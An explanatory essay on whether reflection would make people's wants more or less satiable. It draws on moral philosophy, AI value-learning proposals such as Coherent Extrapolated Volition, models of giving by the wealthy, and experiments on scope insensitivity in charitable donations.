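# Whether idealized preferences are less satiable than actual ones

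## What would it mean for wants to be satiable, and for reflection to change that?

An idealized preference is what a person would want after some specified improvement in their information, reasoning, consistency or character. An actual preference is what the person wants now, as shown by their choices and stated judgments. Moral philosophers have used idealized preferences since the nineteenth century to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it, and since the early 2000s some researchers have proposed them as a goal for very capable artificial intelligence (AI).

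A want is satiable if a small share of the resources within reach would meet it fully or almost fully. Most people's everyday wants seem satiable. Past some point, more money, more years of life or more people helped add little, and the person turns to something else. Nobody has settled whether these wants would stay satiable after reflection. People who knew more and reasoned more carefully might come to want ever more good for ever more beings, or they might find that they needed less than they had thought.

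### From what people want to what they would want

Actual wants are often a poor guide to what would benefit a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She would gain nothing from getting what she wants. Sobel also imagines having no desire for pineapple when he would love the taste, so he would gain from something he does not want.

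Full-information theories of a person's good deal with such cases by defining what is good for her as what she would want for herself if she knew, and could vividly imagine, what each of her options would be like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who let a judge fully acquainted with two options decide which was better for her. Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among its later defenders.

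Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), begins with a man who wants champagne that is sure to disagree with him, and concludes that such a desire shows only apparent good. He then considers a better definition, on which a man's good on the whole is what he would desire now if he foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and felt them fully in imagination. Sidgwick includes "now" because a lack of further wants does not prove that someone has had enough. Some ways of living change what a person is able to want, so that he never regrets them, and Sidgwick thought it all the worse for a man to live until death as "a contented pig" when he might have been something better.

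Theories of this kind usually leave out some of what an informed person would want, such as any wish to sacrifice her own interests for a stranger's, because they are accounts of *her* good. We have to count those wishes when asking whether her wants are satiable, because wants for other people's good might also grow without limit.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version that does keep it in. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B, so Fred's decision is for A but his volition, in Yudkowsky's term, is for B. Fred would choose B if he knew one simple fact, and extrapolated volition also takes in everything else that might change his mind. It is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had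 matured further together. Yudkowsky wanted a very capable AI to work out these wishes and act on them where they agree.

The phrase about the people we wish we were covers more than gaining information. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred would disown the desire to kill once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition. So reflection can remove wants as well as add them, which is a reason to doubt that it must end in wanting more.

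Yudkowsky also graded extrapolations by distance. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the result, medium if agreement would take long education and argument, and long if the person's present self would find the result incomprehensible. For most people, a wish to help a thousand strangers instead of ten is probably a short distance away, while a wish to fill distant galaxies with happy lives seems much further.

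In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) find one main difference between extrapolated volition and philosophers' full-information theories. A full-information theory defines what is good for a person, so it must give an answer in every case, while extrapolated volition is a method an AI might use to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what people value. Both need an account of how to improve the person, and these accounts vary. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, lists more knowledge, more arguments considered and greater self-knowledge. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, adds the end point of a long process of argument or bargaining, and the removal of biases. Critics doubt that such accounts lead to the same wants, or that their results deserve any authority.

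An AI learns human values when it infers which outcomes people prefer, from evidence such as their choices and ratings, and acts on what it infers. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) argues for having AIs learn values rather than writing their goals by hand, because a powerful optimizer tends to push whatever its goal omits to an extreme. It matters whether the wants an AI learns are satiable, because such a system could control enormous resources, and at that scale wants that level off call for very different actions from insatiable ones.

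Current work on AI alignment rarely addresses this question. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They add that the usual training methods treat those preferences as static. A record of what people prefer today contains little information about how reflection would change their wants.

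### Four words for the shape of value

Let r stand for units of resources. Suppose a billion units are available and a person has secured 99. The fraction of her attainable value that she already has depends on the function that turns resources into value.

Value is bounded if it can never exceed some ceiling, however many units anyone adds. For example, if r units give a value of r/(r + 1), then one unit gives 1/2, nine units give 9/10, and 99 units give 99/100, but no amount gives more than 1.

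Under log(1 + r) each further unit also adds less than the one before, which is what economists mean by diminishing returns, but there is no ceiling. Every doubling of 1 + r adds the same amount, however large r already is. In base 10 the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of a billion is 9, so the 99 units secure about two ninths of the possible value, or 22%. (Any other base gives the same ratio.)

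Linear value is simply r. It doubles whenever the quantity doubles, and 99 units amount to about 0.00001% of what a billion would give.

| | r/(r + 1) | log(1 + r) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible value that 99 units secure | 99% | about 22% | about 0.00001% |
| Units that secure half of the possible value | 1 | about 31,600 | 500 million |
| Units that secure 99% of the possible value | 99 | about 813 million | 990 million |

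Diminishing returns do not make a want satiable, as the logarithmic column shows. With about 0.003% of the supply, someone with that want gets half the satisfaction she would get from all of it, but she needs four fifths of the supply to get close to full satisfaction.

A ceiling on value does not make a want satiable either if getting close to it takes too many resources. Under r/(r + 1,000,000,000), value cannot exceed 1, but the entire billion units bring it only to 1/2, and 99 units provide about 0.00002% of that 1/2. A person with this want would act much like someone with a linear want. *No easy eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same point about the universe. If the ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole, and the universe is very large, then everything humanity could do covers such a small part of the curve that it is nearly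 straight there. For wants to be satiable in this case, the ceiling has to be low and apply to the difference humanity itself makes.

The essay puts the number of galaxies within humanity's reach at 20 billion. On a linear view, an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, provided that nobody used the other galaxies for anything extremely good. Someone whose values have a low ceiling could regard the same society as close to perfect.

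Satiability is also different from feeling content, since a person can be content with far less than the best her own values allow, or restless when she is very close to it. People who reach a goal tend to reset their expectations and see new room for improvement, and *No easy eutopia* suggests that this makes a near-perfect future look closer than it is. The essay also warns that future people could make the opposite error by engineering their own preferences so that they are highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

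### Curves from gambles and curves in quantity

A choice between more and less doesn't show which of these shapes a person's function has. All the functions above rise with r, so a person with any of them takes the larger amount when they give up nothing to get it. Evidence about shape has to come from trade-offs against other goods, from judgments about how much better one amount is than another, or from gambles, which are convenient but easy to misread.

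*No easy eutopia* defines value through gambles, with extinction set at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future has a value of 0.8 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. This definition is standard in decision theory, but the resulting curve may bend because of an attitude to risk rather than a view about quantity.

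Suppose a doctor judges that saving 200 lives is twice as good as saving 100. She can save 100 people for certain, or toss a coin and save either 200 or none. She saves the 100 because she thinks it wrong to stake other people's lives on a coin. A value curve fitted to her choices would show steeply diminishing returns, even though she values the second hundred lives as much as the first. The essay's notes allow for something close to this, since they accept that a person may rate a gamble as the more valuable prospect and still think it wrong to take it. So refusing to bet a good world on a tiny chance of a vastly larger one doesn't show that a person thinks the larger world would add little.

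### Who counts, how the curve bends, and what weight it gets

Talk of reflection "expanding" a person's concern can refer to several changes that need not come together.

One way reflection could change a person's wants is by changing whom she cares about. Sidgwick distinguishes what someone would desire, with desires in harmony with reason, if only his own existence counted, from what he would desire with "an equal concern for all existence". The second kind of concern is impartial, so it does not depend on closeness, similarity or acquaintance. Impartial concern alone does not determine how quickly additional resources lose value to a person. Suppose a woman's concern for each individual follows r/(r + 1), where r is the number of units that individual receives, so that 99 units bring any one life to 99% of its ceiling. If she cares about ten people, she needs 990 units to do this for all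 of them. If she cares about a million, she needs 99 million, about a tenth of the supply, and the rest is still of little use to her.

If her circle includes beings who do not yet exist, however, total value can keep rising even though each life has a ceiling. This happens when spare resources can always create another life and each new life counts as much as the last. People with equally wide circles can disagree about whether it does, because their concern may level off at different rates. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes one answer from the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Under what MacAskill calls saturationism, welfare remains the core of what matters, but its value stops accumulating once enough similar lives exist. Someone could hold this view without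 favouring their family, nation or species, and still reach a point where more similar lives add no value.

How much weight a person gives to others is a separate matter from whether her wants are satiable. Suppose she values spending x units on herself at x/(x + 1) and spending y units on others at 1,000y/(y + 1), so that both values are bounded but concern for others has a thousand times the weight. About 104 units, well divided, then secure 99% of all the value she could ever have. Now suppose instead that her concern for others is linear, with a weight of only one millionth per unit. If she has a billion units, she spends 999 on herself and gives away the remaining 999,999,001, because any further unit does more by her own lights when spent on others.

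A large rise in generosity is weak evidence about how easily someone's wants can be satisfied. A student who gives more to charity after an ethics course may only be putting more weight on other people, and a meat-eater who becomes a vegetarian out of concern for animals may only have changed her view of who counts. To show that reflection makes wants insatiable, a study would have to find a change in how the value of extra resources declines as someone gets more, or else concern for so many beings, and such openness to including new ones, that the available resources could never be enough.

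### Growth, contentment, or no single answer

On the growth hypothesis, reflection turns bounded wants into a concern for everyone that rises markedly with scale. Its appeal comes from the suspicion that the thousandth life moves people less than the first only because nobody can picture a thousand lives. Full-information theories remove that limit of imagination, and a person who grasped each life as vividly as the first might see no reason to care less about it.

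The contentment hypothesis starts from a different kind of error. It holds that people want more than they need because they misjudge how good having more will feel, or because rivalry, fear or habit drives them, and that they would disown these motives as Fred would disown his hatred. Without these errors, they would have fewer wants, which modest means could satisfy. Sidgwick's contented pig shows why this contentment has to be one that the person would choose beforehand with a full view of the alternatives. Otherwise it may be only a dulled capacity to want. Such contentment need not be selfish. Someone might wish every being well and think that a world in which all of them had enough lacked nothing important.

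The two hypotheses can each be right about different wants. A person's appetite for money and status might shrink while her concern for strangers grew. How satiable her wants were overall would then depend on how satiable that concern was.

There may also be no single answer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that if no moral facts exist independently of what people think, reflection has many "free parameters", choices that better information and consistency would not settle. People would have to decide how to resolve conflicts among their own preferences, how much to trust first intuitions against simple principles, and how far to move from their starting point. The essay also treats the exact mathematical form of any diminishing returns as a free parameter. Two people who make no mistakes of fact or logic could then end up with different curves, one satisfied by 99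 units and the other still unsatisfied with 900 million.

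## Can someone have enough for themselves and still want ever more for the world?

One person can have both the curve that 99 units satisfy and the curve that 900 million leave unsatisfied. A woman may get nearly all the comfort she could use from a modest income and still think that each further stranger saved from malaria matters as much as the one before. On this view, people have private wants that level off fast and impartial wants that level off slowly or never. Which kind shows in her behaviour depends largely on how much money she has, so she could start to look insatiable just by getting rich, without any reflection or change of values.

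### Two standpoints in one person

Sidgwick gave the idea its classic form at the end of *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought it reasonable for a person to aim at her own greatest good, and equally reasonable for her to treat that good as no more important than anyone else's. He could not show that either principle refutes the other. He also could not show that they always recommend the same act, unless a God or a moral order makes up for every sacrifice. He called this the dualism of practical reason.

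When a woman's own good conflicts with a stranger's, Sidgwick's two principles each give a complete answer, and the answers differ. Anyone who models her as dividing her money between herself and others has to add a weight for the others, and Sidgwick's argument doesn't determine that weight.

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) recast the two standpoints as a person's subjective preferences, which she actually has on whatever grounds, and her ethical preferences, which she would have on impersonal grounds alone. Heath (1988) explains that Harsanyi wanted judgments about social welfare to rest only on ethical preferences. A person arrives at these by imagining that she has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi argued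 that if her preferences from this standpoint are rational, they must rank societies by the average of everyone's utilities.

Average welfare does not rise just because there are more people. A thousand people at a welfare level of 8 have the same average as a million people at that level, although the million have a thousand times as much welfare in total. Someone with Harsanyi's ethical preferences could therefore be close to satisfied once everyone alive was doing very well.

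### How the split depends on wealth

Suppose a woman has W dollars. She spends c on herself and gives away the rest. Her private value is log(c), where log is now the natural logarithm, and her altruistic value is a(W − c), where a is the weight she puts on each dollar given. She wants to maximize the sum of the two.

An extra dollar spent on herself adds about 1/c, which falls as c rises, while an extra dollar given always adds a. The two are equal when c is 1/a, so she spends up to that amount on herself and gives away anything beyond it.

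Let 1/a be $100,000. With $90,000 she gives nothing, and an observer would see no sign of altruism. With $110,000 she gives $10,000, or 9%. With $1 billion she still spends $100,000 on herself and gives away 99.99%.

Economists call preferences of this form quasilinear, and Forethought uses them to state an argument from abundance. If advanced AI makes the people who decide how society goes millions or billions of times richer, then they would devote almost all their resources to doing good, even if their wish to do so were weak. If the woman's altruism were a thousand times weaker, her private spending would rise to $100 million, but she would still give away 90% of a billion dollars and 99.99% of a trillion.

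The argument works only if altruistic value levels off more slowly than private value, though altruistic value need not be linear. If both are logarithmic, she maximizes log(c) + b log(g), where c is the amount she spends on herself and g is the amount she gives. An extra dollar then adds 1/c if she spends it on herself and b/g if she gives it away. These are equal when g is b times c, so she gives away the same share, b/(1 + b), however rich she is.

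The table compares four women who all have the private value log(c) and differ only in how they value giving. The weights are chosen so that each gives $10,000 out of $110,000.

| Value of giving g dollars | Share given out of $110,000 | Out of $1 million | Out of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: g/100,000 | 9.1% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Square root: 0.002√g | 9.1% | 38% | 97% |
| Logarithmic: 0.1 log(g) | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
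| Bounded: 0.4g/(g + 10,000) | 9.1% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The four women give about the same amount at $110,000, but at $1 billion one gives away almost everything and another keeps almost everything. So how much people of ordinary means give is poor evidence about whether their concern for others would ever run out.

The returns to giving can also diminish for reasons unrelated to the giver's values. If a donor pays for malaria nets until everyone at risk has one, her next dollar does less good, even though she cares about the last child as much as the first. A single donor usually gives too little to notice this effect, but it would soon become noticeable if all the world's billionaires gave at once.

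Forethought also points out that the timing of a bargain matters for people with quasilinear preferences. If they bargained now, they might get most of what they want from the goods they tire of quickly. Once they were very rich, their wants for additional goods would be linear and much harder to satisfy. So a survey that found most people easily satisfied at today's incomes could be accurate and still mislead anyone planning for a much richer world.

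All of this assumes that a single function can represent both what a person wants for themselves and what they want for the world, with a definite weight on each. Forethought thinks it likely that most people today have no ranking of outcomes that such a function could represent. Some others may have a ranking that is easy to satisfy, where things are about as good as they can get so long as their own friends and family live well and the future is not terrible. Abundance would not make such a person a large-scale altruist.

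### Billionaires as a test

Billionaires are the closest thing to a test of the argument, because their fortunes far exceed the cost of ordinary comforts. Forethought puts their combined wealth at around $16 trillion and assumes a real return of 5%, so they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that people would not spend a much larger share of their money altruistically even if they were vastly richer.

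The wealth figure holds up. *AI boom helps fuel surge in global billionaire wealth, report says* (Boggs, 2026) cites the research firm Altrata's count of 3,795 billionaires with $15.1 trillion in 2025. The giving figure is much less reliable. Forethought started from the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022, and assigned about a quarter of it to billionaires because they hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. This assumes that billionaires give away the same fraction of their wealth as the rest of the group, but the test was supposed to find out whether that fraction rises with wealth.

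Tax records don't require that assumption. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. Between 2018 and 2020, roughly this group gave 11.4% of its income to charity, including in that income its share of the profits its companies retained. The whole US population gave 1.5%. The gap is smaller as a share of wealth, with the richest giving 0.6% a year and the whole population 0.3%.

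So the very richest Americans do give a larger share than other people, which is hard to reconcile with Forethought's remark that wealth and proportional giving hardly correlate. But the increase is far smaller than the linear row of the table predicts for households that hold $8 billion on average, and some of it may not reflect altruism. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report from a think tank that campaigns against concentrated wealth, estimates that US taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar an ultra-wealthy person donates. A subsidy that large would lead even a mildly generous person to give more.

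The economist David Splinter disputes the measures behind these percentages. His comment in *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025) corrects for family fortunes spread over several tax returns and for capital income that he thinks the study counted twice. Both corrections would tend to raise the share given, though hardly to anywhere near 99%.

A bigger difficulty is that the model allows only for consumption and giving, while billionaires also save. Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20–50% of billionaires' spending, excluding saving and investment. If that share is $50 billion a year, they spend another $50–200 billion on themselves. That leaves $550–700 billion of the assumed return, before tax, which they neither consume nor give away. Their private consumption does seem to level off, as the model predicts, but it is unclear what the savings are for.

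Some people may be saving money now to give it away later. At 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $11.5 million in fifty years, and if the cost of helping someone rises more slowly than that, a donor helps more people by waiting. Forethought expects impartial people to save more than others for this reason. A low rate of giving this year could therefore come from either a miser or an altruist with a very long horizon.

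Bequests give some idea of how much annual giving figures miss. When unmarried members of the Forbes group died, their taxable estates were 45% of their gross estates, a difference Balkir and colleagues attribute mainly to charitable gifts. The gross estates were only 39% of Forbes's estimates of their wealth. Charity therefore received at most about a fifth of the Forbes figure, which is still as much as 35 years of giving at 0.6% a year. Bequests can also take years to reach charity. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports $3.1 billion from the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, seven years after his death.

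Giving statistics count some other gifts too early, because donors often give to foundations, which can hold the money indefinitely. Collins and colleagues found that the 144 US foundations with more than $1 billion paid out a median of 5.1% of their assets in 2024, just above the legal minimum of 5%. Foundations in a much larger database earned an estimated 7.2% a year over five years. A foundation with both rates would earn more than it paid out.

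The Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth in life or by will, makes it possible to check giving over whole lifetimes. Its signers should be the billionaires most likely to fit the model, because they have said they want to give. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Giving Pledge at 15* reports that only 8 of the 22 signers who had died kept the promise, and that three quarters of the original American signers still living remain billionaires. According to Capital Research Center's *A Report on the Giving Pledge*, just one of the 22, Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire fortune of $8 billion before he died. The record of the signers who died is better evidence against the linear model than the 6% figure, because it can't be explained by plans to give later.

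Averages also hide how much billionaires differ. George Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). MacKenzie Scott gave $7 billion in 2025, about a third of the total value of the largest American gifts that year (Lake, 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*). An average of 6% could come from a few people whose concern for others keeps growing with their means and many whose concern is slight or levels off early. The figure is evidence against the idea that great wealth soon makes nearly everyone give nearly everything, but we can infer very little from it about any one billionaire's curve, and nothing about what that curve would look like after reflection.

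### Private wants that need not level off

The model also assumes that private wants are the ones that are satiable. Forethought sees nothing incoherent in a linear selfish want. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good for her as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. Another person might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to his own image while knowing they benefit nobody else.

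A want like this completely changes the model's predictions, because someone with two linear wants spends all her spare money on the stronger one, even if it is only slightly stronger. Suppose the woman with linear altruism also wants extra years of bliss, and she values a dollar spent on them 10% more than a dollar given. She spends about $91,000 on ordinary comforts and everything above that on extra years, so she gives nothing, whether she has $110,000 or $1 billion. If she valued a dollar spent on extra years 10% less than a dollar given, she would buy none and give away 99.99% of her billion.

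Nobody can currently buy a thousand years of bliss, so a linear desire for more life would hardly show in anyone's spending. Billionaires may consume a small part of their income because their private wants are satisfied, or because nothing else they would want is for sale. Forethought expects better technology to widen the scope for selfish spending. If it is right, the private wants that look most satiable today may come to look less so.

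Wants for status differ because they are for positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than other people. Forethought's example is a person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Someone without serious competitors may satisfy such a want easily, since a narrow lead is enough. But between two determined rivals, the want has no limit. If both double their spending, neither gains ground, and general abundance does not help because the rival gets richer too. Billionaires may hold some of the money they neither spend nor give away to satisfy a want of this kind, since the fortune itself puts them ahead.

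It is easier to imagine reflection removing the rivalry than the wish for more life, because wanting another thousand good years involves no obvious mistake. It is harder to say whether copies of oneself are worth having, because that depends on whether a copy's happiness is one's own or somebody else's.

Wants that level off slowly can also be neither selfish nor kind. Forethought lists ideological preferences among those that might absorb most of a very rich society's resources, including those based on a moral view their holders never examined. For example, a believer might want temples of her faith in every reachable galaxy. She could never have enough of them, even though she would gain nothing from them and they might not make anyone living there better off.

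## Do people value scale more when they compare quantities side by side?

How much people give is weak evidence of what they would give if they clearly understood the size of a problem. Researchers can vary how clearly people understand it by describing a cause with a small number to some and a large number to others, showing both numbers side by side, or giving people time to think, and then compare what they offer. According to the growth hypothesis, the thousandth life moves people only weakly because of a failure of imagination. If this is right, offers should track the numbers more closely as people understand the size of the problem more clearly.

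When people don't compare quantities side by side, they often value a large quantity of a good hardly more than a small one. Researchers call this scope insensitivity.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known example comes from a dispute about oil spills. In a method called contingent valuation, economists put a price on things nobody buys by asking people in surveys what they would pay for them. After a spill, a government can use the answers to claim damages on behalf of people who never visit the coast but still mind what happened to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes this use as spreading despite critics' objections.

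In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the accidental deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl. The groups offered about $80, $78 and $88 on average, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the offer by a tenth. Someone who offered $80 for 2,000 birds and valued every bird equally would offer $8,000 for 200,000. Few households could spare that much, but tight budgets don't explain why the group asked about 20,000 birds offered $2 less than the group asked about 2,000.

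Exxon, whose tanker had caused the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, held the copyright on the study and stood to gain if courts came to distrust such surveys. The researchers did conclude that the method was unreliable, and *Experimental Contingent Values for Reducing Environmental Damage from Oil Spills* (1993), a paper from the same project, cites the bird results as evidence that contingent valuation gives inaccurate estimates. This conclusion is about the survey method, and it leaves open whether people really care no more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000, or whether the survey failed to measure how much they care.

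Defenders of the method, including the economist Michael Hanemann, pointed out that the questionnaire also described the three losses as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the whole population. Anyone who went by these percentages would have seen all three losses as negligible.

Later experiments have found a somewhat larger response, though still far from a proportional one. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, asked Americans to imagine an email from a kindergarten collecting money for poor children's Christmas presents. People who read about 20 children said they would give $39 on average, and those who read about 200 said $75. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it was real, people offered less than twice as much money for ten times as many children.

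### Why a number needs another number beside it

The psychologist Christopher Hsee's explanation for results like these is that a quantity is hard to judge on its own. In a 1996 experiment, he asked people what they would pay for a second-hand dictionary. One dictionary was in mint condition, and the other had twice as many entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, because a torn cover is obviously bad but hardly anyone knows how many entries a dictionary should have. Those who saw both offered more for the bigger one.

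Researchers call judging one option alone separate evaluation, and judging two or more side by side joint evaluation. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) cites a similar result from Hsee and colleagues for donations. People asked only about saving 200 polar bears offered no more than people asked only about saving 100, but people who considered both numbers offered almost twice as much for 200 as for 100.

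Erlandsson borrows two terms from later work by Li and Hsee. A feature of an option is evaluable if people can tell how good it is without a comparison, and justifiable if they think it ought to influence their decision. The number of people a project helps is highly justifiable, since almost everyone agrees that helping more is better, but it is hard to evaluate. On this account, people already believed that numbers matter, and the second option only let them apply that belief. Joint evaluation is then a modest case of idealization, because the participant just gets one more piece of information, without anyone arguing with her or trying to improve her character.

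Shares are much easier to judge alone than absolute numbers, because everyone knows that shares run from 0 to 100%. In one of Erlandsson's experiments, people gave an average rating of 79 out of 100 to a medical project that would treat all six patients who needed it. Other people gave an average of 44 to a project that would treat six patients out of 100. This makes it more plausible that people in the bird survey responded to the percentages rather than the absolute numbers.

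### What else comparison brings out

Erlandsson's ten experiments, with 9,187 participants, show that comparing projects often doesn't favour the one that helps more people, so comparison does more than make numbers easier to use. Each participant read about one or two medical projects and either rated them or had to choose one. In some pairs, one project helped more patients and the other had a feature that usually attracts help, such as youth or kinship.

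The table shows the smaller project's average rating minus the larger one's, in points out of 100, and the share of people who picked the smaller project when they had to choose. An "identified" child is one described as a particular individual.

| Smaller project against larger one | Rating gap, judged separately | Rating gap, judged side by side | Chose the smaller project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 identified child, 3 unidentified | +1 | −23 | 13% |
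| 1 relative, 3 strangers | +7 | −5 | 70% |
| 4 patients now, 6 in a year | −1 | +9 | 80% |
| 4 children, 6 adults | −2 | −3 | 60% |
| 4 Americans, 6 Poles | −3 | −4 | 47% |
| 4 women, 6 men | −4 | −8 | 31% |
| 4 of 4 patients in need, 6 of 100 | +29 | +16 | 46% |

The result for the identified child fits the evaluability account best. People who judged only one project rated helping one identified child about as highly as helping three unidentified children, while people who saw both projects clearly preferred to help the three. The second group apparently didn't think a name or a story was a good reason to leave two more children untreated.

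When projects also differed in timing, comparison had the opposite effect and made people less responsive to the number of patients. A project that would treat four patients now and one that would treat six in a year got nearly the same rating when judged separately. When the two were side by side, four in five people chose the smaller project. They could now see the difference in timing, and they took it to be a good reason for their choice. Some of them may have thought that patients a year from now could get help elsewhere.

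Comparing options could also make people more partial. When both projects would treat six patients, people who saw only one project rated helping Americans and helping Poles about the same, but 85% of those who had to choose picked the Americans. Similarly, people who saw projects for six women and six men side by side rated them nearly equally, yet 78% of those who had to choose picked the women, even though Erlandsson had offered them a random number generator to settle ties. So someone who compares her options carefully might become more sensitive to numbers within her own group and care less about people outside it.

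### Asking about one child first

Most appeals for help come one at a time, so Hsee and colleagues designed a way to prompt comparison within a single appeal. In their technique, called unit asking, people first say how much they would give to help one child and then how much they would give for the whole group.

Valuing a smaller unit first raises offers. In the first experiment by Moche and colleagues, people who had first thought about one child offered an average of $90 for the 20 kindergarten children, compared with $47 from people who had not. In the experiment that compared 20 children with 200, those who had first valued a smaller unit offered $63 for the 20 and $204 for the 200. In this group, ten times as many children drew a little over three times as much money, about what we would expect if value grew with the square root of the number. The $204 average is unreliable, though.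 Individual offers for the 200 children had a standard deviation of $931, so a few people who named very large sums pulled the average up.

Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, failed to find this sensitivity to group size in donations. They also tested a longer version of the technique that asked people about a series of increasingly large groups. In four experiments with 2,045 participants, the technique gave offers for the whole group a one-time boost, but the offers did not increase with the group's size. In a fifth experiment, which used contingent valuation instead of donations, the amounts rose with group size whichever way they asked.

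Donations and contingent valuation may differ for a sensible reason. A donor's $50 buys the same presents whether 20 children are waiting or 200. If her concern for others is linear, each dollar does as much good in a large group as in a small one, so she has no reason to give more because more people are in need. Someone asked what saving 200,000 birds is worth is valuing the whole rescue, so the number of birds should affect her answer. A donor's failure to give more when more people are in need is therefore weak evidence of scope insensitivity, and even weaker evidence that her concern is satiable.

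More time and better explanations don't seem to help much either. GiveWell, which recommends charities and directs money to them, commissioned the research organisation IDinsight to run pilot surveys in Kenya and India in 2025 on how poor people weigh saving a life against having more income. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, the survey teams gave respondents time to think, had them explain the task back to the interviewer, asked how certain they were and used scripts meant to make people answer hypothetical questions more realistically. None of this made answers more consistent with the size of the benefits than they had been in IDinsight's 2019 survey.

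In IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of the Kenyan respondents also said they would choose a programme that saved one more child's life over a cash programme, no matter how many extra people received cash. If they meant it literally, they put a ceiling on the value of other people's extra income, below the value of one child's life. Many gave moral principles as their reason, and some may have refused to put a price on a child. Neither is a mistake that more time to think would necessarily correct. IDinsight now suggests having people discuss such choices in groups.

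### When people learn about their own inconsistency

Suppose a woman discovers that she gives more to an appeal showing one child's name and photograph than to an appeal about millions of hungry people. She can remove the inconsistency by caring more about the millions (levelling up) or less about the one child (levelling down). The growth hypothesis holds only if people level up.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested which of these two things people do. They took no view on how much people should give, so the only error they attributed to donors was treating lives inconsistently.

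In the first study, an experimenter paid 121 people sitting alone in a student centre in Pennsylvania $5 each, in one-dollar bills, to fill in a survey about technology. Each person also got an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some letters showed Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures on food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. Half of the participants first read a short lesson on research showing that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a girl who fell into a well in Texas and drew more than $700,000 in donations.

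Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson almost eliminated the inconsistency, mainly because people gave Rokia less than half as much.

The lesson said that people respond "more" to individuals, and participants may have taken that to mean "too much". Small and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 99 people, in which half of the lessons said instead that people respond "less" to statistics. The wording made no significant difference to either kind of gift.

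In a third study, which included no lesson, some of the 159 participants received a letter with both Rokia's story and the statistics. They gave $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 from people who saw only Rokia's story and $1.14 from people who saw only the statistics. If the figures had worked as extra reasons to help, the letter with both should have raised the most. As the researchers acknowledge, though, the statistics may have made people think $5 would achieve very little. Someone could believe that and still care just as much about Rokia.

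The fourth study was meant to rule this out. Before reading the appeal, 165 participants either did arithmetic, such as working out how far an object travels in six minutes, or described their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who had described their feelings, but the two groups' gifts in response to the statistics did not differ significantly. Arithmetic about a moving object gives people no reason to think famine relief is hopeless, so a calculating frame of mind seems to have weakened the response to Rokia directly.

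The evidence that people came to care less is weaker. In the first study, participants also rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt and how much of a duty they had to help. The lesson did not significantly change these ratings. It seems to have changed how readily people acted on their sympathy rather than how much sympathy they had.

The finding that started this research has since failed to replicate. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) ran a preregistered version of the first study, using hypothetical donations, and found that people were no more generous to an identified child than to statistical victims. FORRT's replication database lists this as a failed replication in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, with an estimated effect of zero. The margin of error excludes any effect that would explain more than about 0.3%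 of the variation in donations.

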